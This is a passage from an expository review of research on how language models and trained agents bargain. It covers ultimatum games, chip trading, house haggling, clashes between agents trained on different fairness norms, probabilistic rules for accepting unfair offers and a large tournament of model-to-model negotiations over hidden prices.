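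Economists often model the refusals with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to AI systems. When a person gets less than the other side, the formula subtracts α times the difference from their payoff, where α measures how much they dislike being behind. If the responder gets y from a pot of 100, accepting is worth y − α(100 − 2y), and refusing is worth zero. With α = 0.5, the responder refuses anything below 25. No value of α makes the responder refuse an equal split. Researchers can estimate α from the lowest offer that a person or model usually accepts.

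This dislike differs from the spite discussed earlier, because it applies only to an agent that is behind. Two agents who dislike being behind can always agree on an equal split if they agree on what counts as equal. Self-serving judgements of fairness can prevent this. For example, one person may think it fair to give up no more than eight chips, while the other thinks it fair to receive at least twelve. The economist George Loewenstein told Scientific American, for *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, that in such cases people will often take a loss instead of an outcome they consider unfair.

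Whether a refusal is an error depends on what the responder wants. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that refusing a low offer makes sense if the responder values fairness or self-respect as well as money. But it also cites experiments in which sad people refused more unfair offers than happy or neutral people did, and disgust raised refusals further. If a mood unrelated to the offer changes the answer, the refusal seems less likely to reflect a settled value. This is another form of the grudge problem for AI systems trained on human text.

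### People, language models and Bayesian agents in a trading game

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people and programs play the same trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of each colour. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. The players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, for nine turns in total, and the other two decided at the same time whether to accept. The game had versions with two, three and four colours. Players could see one another's chips and past trades but could not talk.

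The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States, who kept the money they gained from trading. Groups of GPT-4o models, Gemini 1.5 Pro models and Bayesian agents then replayed the games with the same starting chips and values. The Bayesian agents, which the researchers programmed for this game, began with probabilities for the other players' private values and ruled out values that did not fit each acceptance or refusal. They proposed whichever trade had the highest expected gain for themselves and accepted any trade that left them better off.

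Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain that trading could produce if every player's values were public and nobody ended up worse off. Because of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, players with private values are unlikely to reach this maximum, so a shortfall does not by itself indicate a mistake. The groups achieved the following shares of it, and their accepted trades also looked different:

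| Players | Share of largest possible gain (two / three / four colours) | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade (three colours) | Median number of chips given per chip received (accepted trades, three colours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% / 59% / 54% | $1.21 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69% / 62% / 54% | $0.44 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% / 42% / 37% | $0.33 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian agents | 74% / 80% / 73% | $3.17 | 0.9 |

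GPT-4o and people created about the same total gain, with no statistically significant difference, but they bargained differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and in a survey after the game they often mentioned fairness and cooperation. But an even swap of chips may not divide the gain equally. Suppose both players value green chips at $0.50, while the proposer values red chips at $0.90 and the responder values them at $0.45. Swapping one green chip for one red chip then gains the proposer $0.40 and the responder $0.05. People may have judged fairness by the number of chips because everyone could see it, while the values were private.

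The language models often gave more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other players rarely refused their offers. The Bayesian agents demanded more and were often refused, yet gained the most overall. So how often other players accept an agent's offers does not necessarily show how well it bargains. Qian and colleagues warn that an agent as accommodating as the language models could give away too much to an opponent that exploits it.

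Some of the models' trades were against their own interests. In the two-colour game, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of $0.31 on the trades it proposed and others accepted, even though it was told to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that lost money. The cause may have been poor arithmetic rather than generosity, because the website showed human proposers what their chips would be worth after a trade, while the models had to work this out from a list of values. Either way, it is hard to see these losses as a copy of a human bias.

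Qian and colleagues suggest that the models may be accommodating because their training rewarded smooth and cooperative conversation, gave them little feedback about the results of negotiations, or taught them to avoid lopsided outcomes. The experiment could not separate these causes. It also tested just one game, without conversation or lasting reputations, and its main models date from 2024. Two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did worse, and about 90 percent of their offers swapped one chip for one chip. The researchers attribute these even swaps to a tendency of small models to repeat simple templates, although even swaps had looked like a human fairness norm.

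### Haggling over a house

The chip game measured gains and fairness but not how stubbornly players bargained. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models make concessions when they haggle over a house. The seller asks $240,000 but would accept $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, so the surplus is $10,000 and a price of $230,000 splits it equally. The human data came from an earlier experiment. The model data came from four small OpenAI models, each of which played both sides of 100 negotiations.

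They fitted an S-shaped curve to each negotiator's offers. On such a curve, the offers barely move at first, then change quickly, then level off. The Concession-Rigidity Index measures how much of the negotiation falls outside the quick stretch:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T),

where T is the number of turns and a is the steepness of the curve, so that 1.32/|a| is the length of the quick stretch in turns. A negotiator who makes all its concessions in a short burst scores close to 1, and one who concedes steadily throughout scores close to 0. Human buyers scored 0.64 over an average of 5.6 turns, which means that their quick stretch lasted about two turns. Human sellers scored 0.72. The models' buyers scored between 0.008 and 0.39, and their sellers between 0.56 and 0.74.

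By this index, people were more rigid than the models, except that GPT-4o-mini was about as rigid as people when selling. But the people who held firm and then moved quickly usually settled on an equal split, with a median price of $230,000, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean stubbornness.

All four models' buyers centred their offers on $225,000, the seller's reservation price. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at that price, which gave the buyer the whole surplus, while o4-mini's median was $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano's was $228,500. Shah and colleagues see this as a failure to judge the other side's position, but the buyers' instructions may be a simpler explanation. The seller's reservation price was private, so it is odd that every model's buyer centred its offers on exactly that number. The buyer instructions that the paper prints for a related set of scenarios give $225,000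 as the buyer's target price. If the main experiment used the same target, the buyers may just have been following their instructions.

Other results are harder to explain this way. Several models' sellers revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. This did not prevent a sale, but a seller that reveals its limit is not maximising its payoff. A person might make the same mistake, but the human sellers in this comparison typically got half the surplus.

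In the related scenarios, Shah and colleagues strengthened or weakened the position of one or both sides, for example by telling the buyer that it had several similar houses to choose from. The models often ignored this or responded in the wrong direction. With the buyer in the stronger position, o4-mini's median price was $235,000, the worst deal the buyer could accept. When the researchers left out the description of the house and the prices of similar ones, the median dropped to $225,000. Leaving out facts that should have made little difference thus moved the whole surplus from the seller to the buyer. No people played these versions, so it is unknown how much better they would have done.

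The experiment tested four small models from 2024 and 2025, so it gives only weak support to the claim by Shah and colleagues that better models do not negotiate better. It does identify kinds of failure to look for when newer models haggle with each other.

### Language models and unfair offers

The ultimatum game allows the most direct comparison with people because the outcome depends on one decision. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared the choices of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models with existing data from people. As responders, all the models except DeepSeek were willing to accept less money than people were (p < 0.01 for each difference). So most of the models were closer than people to a responder who cares only about money.

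Accepting less makes agreement more likely, but it does not show that the models were better bargainers. It is the right choice in a single round. In repeated dealings, however, a partner that learns it can offer less will do so, and a reputation for refusing low offers can be worth more than the money lost by refusing them. The results for DeepSeek also show how much models can differ, so no single model's results can be generalized to all language models.

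*Sparks of Rationality* tested whether emotions affect models as they affect people. It induced sadness or disgust in the models, then used neutral wording to offer them every possible unfair split of pots of different sizes in the ultimatum game. Most of the models refused more offers when sad or disgusted, as people do. The paper cautiously suggests that descriptions of how emotions change people's refusals are probably in the models' training data, because the ultimatum game is one of the best-known experiments in economics. A model that has learned what sad people do in this game may be repeating a published finding, which would tell us little about how it would respond to a rival's offer over land or energy.

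### What would show that a habit came from human text

Similar behaviour in people and models can have several causes. A model may have absorbed the habit from stories and conversations, learned about it from research papers, or acquired it in later training unrelated to human bargaining. Refusing low offers can also earn an agent more in repeated games, so it could learn to do this without any human example. Even when a model behaves differently from people, it may have acquired the human habit in pretraining and had it hidden by later training.

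Researchers could separate these causes by testing the same model after each stage of training. If a model refuses low offers after pretraining and becomes more willing to accept them after supervised fine-tuning, the refusals probably came from the pretraining text and the willingness from the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a model continues whatever text it receives and may imitate whichever character the prompt suggests, so researchers would need to repeat the test with many wordings.

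Changing the training text would give stronger evidence about whether models learn to refuse unfair offers from accounts of people bargaining. Researchers could train two small models the same way, but leave those accounts out of one model's text. If only the other model refused unfair offers, the accounts would be the likely cause. A third model, whose text included ordinary bargaining but no research on the ultimatum game, would show whether the habit came from accounts of ordinary bargaining or from descriptions of experiments. This would be expensive with the largest models, and results from small ones might not apply to them.

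Researchers can also use a new game with the same payoffs as the ultimatum game but a different story and no published results. This would make it harder for a model to repeat what people are known to do. If the model still refused offers, and its refusals changed with its mood in the same way, it would be more plausible that it had a general habit of refusing.

The mock lawsuit would be a useful test of self-serving bias in language models, which matters more for conflict than the willingness to accept a small share. Separate copies of one model could read the same newly written case file, one as plaintiff and one as defendant, and predict the judge's award. Any consistent gap between their predictions would be a bias, because the copies would have the same abilities and facts. Researchers could also assign the roles only after the predictions, as in the 1995 experiment, and check whether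 the gap disappeared. The chip game and the house sale didn't measure this bias, so they don't show whether language models are optimistic enough about their own side to leave no deal that both sides would accept.

Agents that learn to bargain without any human text may also reject offers that would benefit them, as agents trained separately on different fairness norms can. If they do, human text is not necessary for this kind of failure, and removing human bias from the training data would not be enough to prevent it.

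## Agents trained separately on different ideas of fairness

Two agents can each learn to cooperate well with a training partner and still get nothing from each other, because training taught them different fairness norms. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) appears to have been the first paper to show this in trained agents. Its motivating example was two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and release the systems without first agreeing on norms. The agents in the experiments were small programs that learned simple games by trial and error, without any human text. The results are therefore now historical evidence that this kind of failure can happen, and they give little idea of how often it would happen with current systems.

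### One game, several fair answers

In the simplest of these games, players X and Y each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, X gets 4 and Y gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. The game is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky (also known as Battle of the Sexes), in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

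Both matching outcomes are efficient, and common fairness norms choose differently between them:

- A norm that maximises the total chooses B, which is worth 5 to the pair, while S is worth 4.
- A norm that favours whoever is worse off chooses S, where that player gets 2 instead of 1.
- The Nash product multiplies the players' gains over having no agreement, and comes to 4 for either outcome. If the players follow a coin toss that both can see, X averages 3 and Y averages 1.5. The product is then 4.5, the highest possible, so this norm chooses the coin toss.

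Another norm, from Kalai and Smorodinsky, gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get. It also leads to the coin toss, which gives X three quarters of 4 and Y three quarters of 2.

Suppose the players repeat the game, and one aims for the largest total while the other favours the worse-off side. The first chooses B every time, the second chooses S every time, and both earn zero in every round. This can happen even when each gives up its own preferred outcome, with X choosing S out of concern for Y and Y choosing B because it makes the total larger.

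All these norms are impartial, meaning that their verdicts would stay the same if the players swapped places. This rules out some demands. If the two matching outcomes paid 15 and 10, or 1 and 11, no impartial norm would favor the second, so a player who insisted on it would just be selfish. Impartiality also settles the ordinary version of Bach or Stravinsky, where the outcomes pay 3 and 2, or 2 and 3. Every impartial norm recommends flipping a fair coin, and two agents from unrelated developers could work that out separately. In the 4–1 game, however, each side can defend its choice on principle.

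Whether the game is lopsided depends on the units. If Y's payoffs were counted in units half the size, the outcomes would pay 4 and 2, or 2 and 4, and the game would be symmetric. Norms that add or compare payoffs need a common unit, and a system that pursues digits of pi and one that pursues sunflowers don't obviously share a unit. The Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky norm give the same answer in any units, which seems to be an advantage, but each has a drawback. Under the Nash product, a player can end up worse off because the available payoffs improved, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky norm, an option that nobody picks can change the choice between the others. With better reasoning, both sides would see these drawbacks, but that wouldn't settle which one to accept.

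### Meeting an agent from another training run

Stastny and colleagues compared self-play, where two agents meet that trained together, with cross-play, where two agents meet that trained separately. They used four games. In two of them, there is one obvious way to cooperate:

- One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the earlier example of a surprise attack, but played repeatedly.
- In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. The pair does best if each collects only its own colour.

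The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems, where several cooperative outcomes compete:

- One is the 4–1 game, played repeatedly.
- In the asymmetric Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on the cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can take the disagreement coin. Always sharing the cooperation coin gives the largest total, but one player benefits more. A norm that also values equality lets the other player take a disagreement coin now and then.

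Some agents learned in the ordinary way, treating their opponent as fixed. Others used Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which an agent is not told which outcome is fair and takes into account how a change in its own behaviour will alter what its opponent learns next.

The researchers choose the norm for the other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The algorithm trains one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the norm and another that minimises the opponent's reward. The agent cooperates using the first policy until it detects cheating, then punishes using the second. The researchers used two norms, the total payoff and the total minus a penalty for inequality. In a single round of the 4–1 game, the second norm gives B a score of 5 − 3β and S a score of 4, where β is the weight of the penalty, so it favours S when β is above one third.

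To compare the games, Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0, for a failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under a norm w:

score = (w(result) − w(failure)) / (w(best) − w(failure)).

They did this for each norm in the experiment and kept the higher score. This measure is generous because a pair gets full marks for satisfying either norm.

Agents typically kept cooperating in cross-play when there was one obvious way to cooperate. In the asymmetric games, their scores fell slightly when they had the same norm and sharply when they had different norms.

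The researchers did not give the LOLA agents in the 4–1 game a norm. Some training runs settled on one efficient outcome and some on another, and agents from runs that had settled differently failed when paired. Chance differences between runs were enough to create a normative disagreement, so two developers could produce incompatible agents without either making a choice about fairness.

Tit-for-tat agents that were supposed to maximise the total in the 4–1 game sometimes learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded those runs. Developers who agreed on a norm might therefore see more mismatches than these results suggest, unless they also checked what their agents had learned. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents leaned towards equality. Those classed as maximising the total differed so little from the rest that they caused hardly any additional failure,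 so the evidence for a sharp drop in that game comes from the tit-for-tat agents.

### A different norm mistaken for cheating

In the 4–1 game, a tit-for-tat agent does not punish a partner that follows another norm, because the partner gains nothing by choosing S against B. The agent has no way to respond, so the mismatch continues. In the asymmetric Coin Game, a partner does gain something by taking a disagreement coin. Some agents classified this as cheating and punished it, even though the partner was following an impartial norm.

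The scores for tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game show how much this could cost. The rows give the norm of one player and the columns the norm of the other, and some agents could follow either:

| | Largest total | Total with equality | Either norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total with equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either norm | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

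Agents with different norms scored 0.12 with the norms assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped, probably because the two players have different roles. If the player that gains more from the cooperation coin insists on the largest total, while its partner expects an occasional coin of its own, the partner takes one and the first player punishes it. With the norms swapped, the player that gains more would tolerate its partner taking a coin, but the partner never does, so there is nothing to punish and the score stays high.

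If this explanation is right, a mismatch in fairness norms does harm only when each side holds the norm that favours itself. This mismatch is likely if AI systems judge fairness as the people in the mock lawsuit did, or if each developer picks a norm that suits its own interests.

### Agents that can switch norms

Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of tit-for-tat starts with one norm from a set it accepts. If the other side seems to be following a different norm, the agent draws again from its set. It punishes only after ruling out this explanation. Suppose two agents in the 4–1 game both accept either norm and redraw at random after each round in which their norms differ. Half of their redraws will match, so a mismatch will last two rounds on average instead of forever.

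In experiments with the 4–1 game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of norms did not overlap. In the asymmetric Coin Game, making one agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was made flexible.

A flexible agent is at a disadvantage because it ends up following a rigid agent's norm. If X accepts either outcome in the 4–1 game and Y accepts only S, X gets 2 instead of 4. X's developer would still prefer this to zero, but might wish it had built the rigid agent.

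Suppose each developer chooses between a rigid agent that insists on its own favourite outcome and a flexible one. The payoffs here ignore the few rounds that flexible agents lose while searching. If both agents are flexible, X averages 3 and Y averages 1.5. Against a flexible partner, a rigid X gets 4 and a rigid Y gets 2. Two rigid agents get nothing. Each developer therefore does best with a rigid agent if the other's is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. In one equilibrium, each developer builds a rigid agent a third of the time, so one pair in nine earns zero.

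Stastny and colleagues also proved that this tradeoff doesn't depend on their algorithm. Suppose two pairs of policies are both equilibria but maximise different norms, and an agent from one pair plays against its counterpart from the other. Neither agent can get more than the lower of its payoffs in the two original pairs. If X's B policy got more than 2 against a partner committed to S, X would gain by switching to that policy in the pair that plays S, so that pair would not be an equilibrium. In the 4–1 game, X can therefore get at most 2 and Y at most 1, which is worse for the pair than either B or S. An agent that does better than this against partners with other norms must give some partner a reason to exploit it.

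The problem is easier when both sides want exactly the same thing. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a method for cooperating with unfamiliar partners. It pairs every agent in a training population with every other and uses the scores to identify their conventions. When goals are shared, an agent that adapts to its partner's convention may settle for a worse result, but its partner shares the loss. In bargaining, one side can profit from the other's adaptability. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) gives an example of this kind of risk, in which a language model fine-tuned against a fixed partner earned significantly more than the partner did.

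### Accepting most unfair offers

In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), Yudkowsky proposes a rule for a responder who thinks an equal split is fair. The responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If the responder refused everything worse than an equal split, it would get nothing from a proposer whose idea of fairness differed by a penny, and if it accepted everything, proposers would offer it very little.

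Suppose the pot is 100 and a fair share is 50. If the proposer tries to keep 60, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer's expected payoff is then slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so it would do better to offer an equal split and get 50 for certain. In general, the responder accepts with a probability just under F/K, where F is the proposer's fair share and K is the amount it tries to keep. The responder should also set the probability slightly further below F/K as the offer gets worse, so that the proposer's expected payoff keeps falling.

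The responder's rule is much more lenient than people are. It would accept about 71 percent of offers of 3 out of 10, while people accepted only 45 percent in one set of results cited on the page. The page suggests that people's harshness may make sense when some responders are too lenient. If every responder accepts such offers 70 percent of the time, a proposer who makes them expects 4.90, less than the 5 from an even split. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts them 90 percent of the time and the rest 70 percent, offering 3 to everyone earns more than an even split.

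A proposer can use the rule too. If a responder insists on 90 out of 100, the proposer can offer that much at most 55 percent of the time, which gives the responder slightly less than 50 on average. The responder therefore gains nothing by being stubborn, even if it locked in its demand beforehand. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that applies the rule to pay, objected that a proposer that has already fixed its offer can't respond to the threat of refusal, so the responder only hurts itself by refusing. The reply is that a responder known to make exceptions for fixed offers would receive more of them. This holds only if proposers can predict what the responder will do.

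Others also have to believe that the agent is really leaving the decision to chance. In the post's first-person example, an employee told his employer there was a 100 percent chance he would stay if he got the highest performance rating, a 90 percent chance if he got an average one, and a lower chance for worse ratings. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll, though the employee had offered to set up a random draw that the boss could check. An AI system whose refusal starts a fight would need such a check more.

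### The cost of sincere disagreement

The rule deters greed, but it also penalises honest disagreement about what is fair. Suppose the proposer sincerely believes that 60–40 is fair because it contributed more, while the responder believes in an equal split. The proposer offers 40, and the responder refuses about one time in six. On average, the proposer gets 50 and the responder 33, so 17 of the 100 units are lost although neither side tried to exploit the other. If the proposer thought 80–20 was fair, more than a third of the pot would be lost on average. The responder can't waive the penalty for sincere proposers, because greedy proposers would then claim to be sincere.

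Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* argues that an agent should be willing to accept an unfair bargain, but only if the other side also does worse than it would in the fair one. If 12 points each is fair and the agents get 8 each without a deal, an agent should refuse a bargain that gives it 9 and the other side 14. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side would have done better by agreeing to the fair bargain. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

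In the comments on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side the share that the other side considers fair for it. In the 60–40 dispute, the proposer would get 50 and the responder 40, so the waste would fall from 17 units to 10. They could do this with a lottery that gives a 60–40 split half the time, an equal split 40 percent of the time and nothing 10 percent of the time. In the 4–1 game, the same rule gives X 2 and Y 1, the ceiling that Stastny and colleagues derived.

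Armstrong's version wastes less because it imposes no penalty beyond the disagreement itself, but it gives the proposer no reason to moderate its demand. The proposer gets 50 whether it claims that 60 or 90 is fair, and the higher claim only reduces what the responder gets. One commenter pointed out that even slight ill will would then lead the proposer to claim 90. Another replied that the lenient version is best for both sides if they truly disagree and neither gives in to blackmail. So the right penalty depends on how likely the other side is to be greedy or spiteful, which each side would find hard to verify.

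A responder must reject unfair offers much more often to deter a strongly spiteful proposer. Suppose the proposer counts each unit the responder gets as half a unit lost, as in the earlier example. An equal split is then worth 25 to the proposer, and keeping 60 is worth 40. To make the unfair offer unattractive, the responder must accept it less than 25/40, or 62.5 percent, of the time, instead of less than 83 percent.

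The rule must also account for what the proposer gets after a refusal, as Yudkowsky noted in 2013. In A and B's dispute over 100 units, a fight is worth 40 to each side. If A demands 55, it gains 15 over fighting, compared with 10 from an equal split. B must therefore accept with a probability just under 10/15, so a sincere disagreement of 5 units leads to a fight just over a third of the time.

Clifton lists Yudkowsky's rule and norm-adaptive policies among the ways to reduce miscoordination. He also lists safe Pareto improvements, which would make miscoordination less harmful when it happens.

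### Would language models fail in the same way?

Language models can talk before they choose, and they can recognise another fairness norm. They might therefore avoid the mismatch that trapped the small agents, although each side could still want the other to switch. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with language models whose training gave them different impartial norms, but researchers have tested parts of the question.

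*GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that different models playing each other in games representing AI safety risks chose the best joint outcome 6 percentage points less often, on average, than copies of one model did. Most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. But different ideas of fairness probably explain little of this gap, because in 90 percent of the scenarios the same outcome had the largest total payoff, the best result for the worse-off side and the highest Nash product. The exceptions were all in Chicken, where each side wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does.

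Copies of one model can fail to coordinate even when they share the same norms. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies did well when the best plan was to make the same choice. Several smaller models did badly in Battle of the Sexes, because two copies with the same information and reasoning had nothing to break the tie between their roles. A shared norm helps in such a game only if it specifies a tie-breaker, such as a coin toss that both can see.

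Selfishness can also make agreement less likely. The models in *FAIRGAME* (2025) mostly coordinated in repeated Battle of the Sexes games, but coordination dropped dramatically when their instructions gave them selfish personalities. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, pairs of models instructed to be fair always reached agreement in ultimatum games, while pairs instructed to be greedy did so about 94 percent of the time. The fair models presumably had similar ideas of fairness, so this test resembles cross-play with a shared norm.

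Most language models may share a norm, since they learned from similar text. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes negotiations over resources for projects in which both agents asked for the same amount in 12.5 percent of rounds. Nearly half of these rounds had a suboptimal result, because the projects needed different amounts. Equal splits are easy to agree on, so a habit of proposing them could prevent a clash of norms but waste some of the gains.

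Language models also seem to differ. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that models playing the ultimatum game sometimes maximised their profit, sometimes chose as people do and sometimes gave away large shares. The generous offers reflected the risk that the responder would refuse, so a model that looks altruistic may just expect its partner to be demanding, and might offer less to one it expected to be more accommodating. Models also differ in how readily they punish. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), models judged how one player had split $30 with another and could give up part of a $10 reward to wipe out an unfair player's earnings. Several punished in much the same way as people do, while Qwen-2.5 rarely punished. A model that punishes unfairness could make the same mistake as the tit-for-tat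 agents if its partner had a different norm.

A direct test would need separately trained models. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found that language models debating questions of value tend to reach an artificial consensus, and that using a different model for each point of view significantly reduced it. Two copies of one model instructed to follow different norms might, because of what they have in common, reach an agreement that systems from two developers would not.

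## Haggling with hidden prices: 15,000 negotiations between language models

When a buyer and a seller keep their price limits secret, neither knows how large the surplus is, or whether there is one, so they can't disagree about which division of it is fair. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had language models haggle under these conditions 15,000 times. They then trained two smaller models and measured how each stage of training changed the way the models bargained.

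### One item and two secret limits

In each negotiation, a seller and a buyer bargain over one of 2,332 products from Craigslist and Amazon data. Each side knows its own reservation price but not the other's, and both can look up the product's highest and lowest past price. The seller names a price, then the two sides take turns for up to ten rounds. Either can walk away at any time with nothing gained or lost.

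In free conversation, it is often unclear whether a price someone mentions is an offer. Bergemann and colleagues therefore let the models send any message, but required them to make, accept or reject offers by tool call, a formatted command that a program carries out. Accepting an offer closed the deal at that price.

In one example from the paper, a buyer and a seller negotiate over a used laptop with past prices between $800 and $1,500. The seller needs at least $900 and the buyer will pay up to $1,200, so the surplus is $300. The seller asks $1,400, the buyer offers $950, the seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer offers $1,050, and the seller accepts. Each side gains $150. In a second example, the buyer will pay at most $850 and the seller needs $1,100. No price suits both, so the buyer is right to quit.

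The tournament used 400 items with a possible gain and 200 without one. Bergemann and colleagues measured three things:

- The rate of loss-making deals is how often a model accepts a price that is worse for it than no deal.
- The surplus share is how much of the gain a model gets when it makes a deal that benefits both sides. A laptop seller who gets $1,050 has a share of 50 percent.
- The deal rate is the same as before, except that it also covers negotiations without a possible gain, where it should be zero.

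The models' instructions forbade loss-making deals and advised them to open aggressively, pace their concessions and walk away when appropriate.

### Results for five models

The models were o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each of them bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 items. All five have since been overtaken by newer models. The table gives each model's average over its five opponents, first as buyer and then as seller:

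| Model | Surplus share | Deal rate where a gain was possible | Own loss-making deals where no gain was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% / 77.0% | 98.0% / 95.6% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 72.6% | 96.7% / 91.7% | 0.0% / 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% / 57.7% | 94.0% / 95.2% | 0.2% / 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% / 49.6% | 94.4% / 92.1% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% / 57.6% | 86.4% / 94.9% | 0.4% / 1.9% |

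Every model accepted a loss in less than 1 percent of its negotiations where a gain was possible. Sellers usually got more of the surplus than buyers, probably because they named the first price, but this advantage depended heavily on the model. The seller got 51.5 percent of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 played itself and 67.7 percent when o3 played itself. Flash got only 11.6 percent when it bought from o3.

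### Opening high and then moving

o3 had the largest share and the highest deal rate in both roles, although a demanding bargainer might be expected to close fewer deals. Its lead in deal rate as a seller was tiny. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its reservation price on average, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55 percent of the remaining distance to its reservation price in each round, slightly more than any other seller.

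For an item listed on Craigslist at $200, the paper's rules put the seller's reservation price between $60 and $90 and the buyer's between $40 and $210. A seller with a reservation price of $75 that followed o3's averages would ask for $228, then $144, then $106. One that followed GPT-4.1's averages would ask for $155, then $113, then $93. No buyer could afford $228, so the o3-like seller's first price only sets a starting point. Even after a large concession, its second price is close to the other seller's first. A buyer who can afford $144 may take it, and one who can't will soon see a lower price. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as a form of price discrimination, in which a seller finds out what each customer will pay and charges accordingly.

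Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite as a buyer. It gave up 67 percent of its remaining room in each round, compared with 47 percent for o3, and its negotiations were the shortest. It earned a small share, which makes sense given these concessions. It also closed the fewest deals, although an agent that gives way so easily might be expected to close more. Bergemann and colleagues link its low deal rate to walking away more often.

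A possible reason is that an agent that concedes quickly soon has little left to offer. Suppose a buyer can pay at most $150 and starts at $90. At Flash's pace, its next three bids are $130, $143 and $148. If the seller is still asking for $160, quitting may look like the only option, even if the seller would have come down in the next round. At o3's pace, the bids are $118, $133 and $141, so the buyer can still offer more in return for another concession.

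The results for individual pairs also suggest that high opening demands did not prevent deals. Flash reached agreement with o3, the most aggressive opener, in 91.5 percent of negotiations with a possible gain, but with DeepSeek-V3, the most moderate, in only 83.3 percent. When o3 bought from another o3, the two agreed 99.3 percent of the time, the highest rate of all 25 pairings.

These are correlations among five models that differ in many ways, and the researchers did not vary the opening price while keeping everything else the same. Flash's results as a seller were much better. There was also some sign of the expected trade-off, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the slowest seller to concede and had the lowest deal rate. It still outperformed three of the other four models, since its larger share more than made up for the missed deals.

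### When firmness is a flaw

By the earlier definition of stubbornness, o3 was demanding but not stubborn, because it kept making concessions. The people who haggled over a house weren't stubborn either, despite their high rigidity scores. So neither a high opening demand nor a delay in conceding shows that an agent bargains badly.

For the question of conflict, the deal rate matters more than the surplus share, because the whole surplus is lost when the two sides miss a deal but none is lost when they reach a lopsided one. The most demanding of the five models had the highest deal rate, and the buyer that conceded fastest had the lowest of any buyer.

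However, pressure can also produce deals that should not happen. When o3 was the buyer and no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of negotiations and Flash in 9.5 percent. Such deals reduce the two sides' combined gain. If the buyer values an item at $850 and the seller needs $1,100, a sale at $840 gains the buyer $10 but loses the seller $260. An ideal bargainer in o3's place would also have accepted these deals, so the error was the seller's.

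The game also made bluffing unusually safe, because delay carried no penalty and a failed negotiation left both sides where they had started. If A and B were negotiating over land and energy, and either could gain by attacking first, A's demand for three times what it needed might convince B that talking was pointless. The tournament therefore shows that high demands are compatible with agreement when neither delay nor failure leaves a side worse off than it started, but not that they are safe in a dangerous dispute.

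### How many deals would ideal bargainers miss?

Across all 25 pairings, the models agreed in about 94 percent of the negotiations where a gain was possible. As context for the missed deals, Bergemann and colleagues cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, under which private information makes some missed deals unavoidable. They do not calculate how many deals ideal bargainers would have missed, but their rules for setting reservation prices allow a rough estimate.

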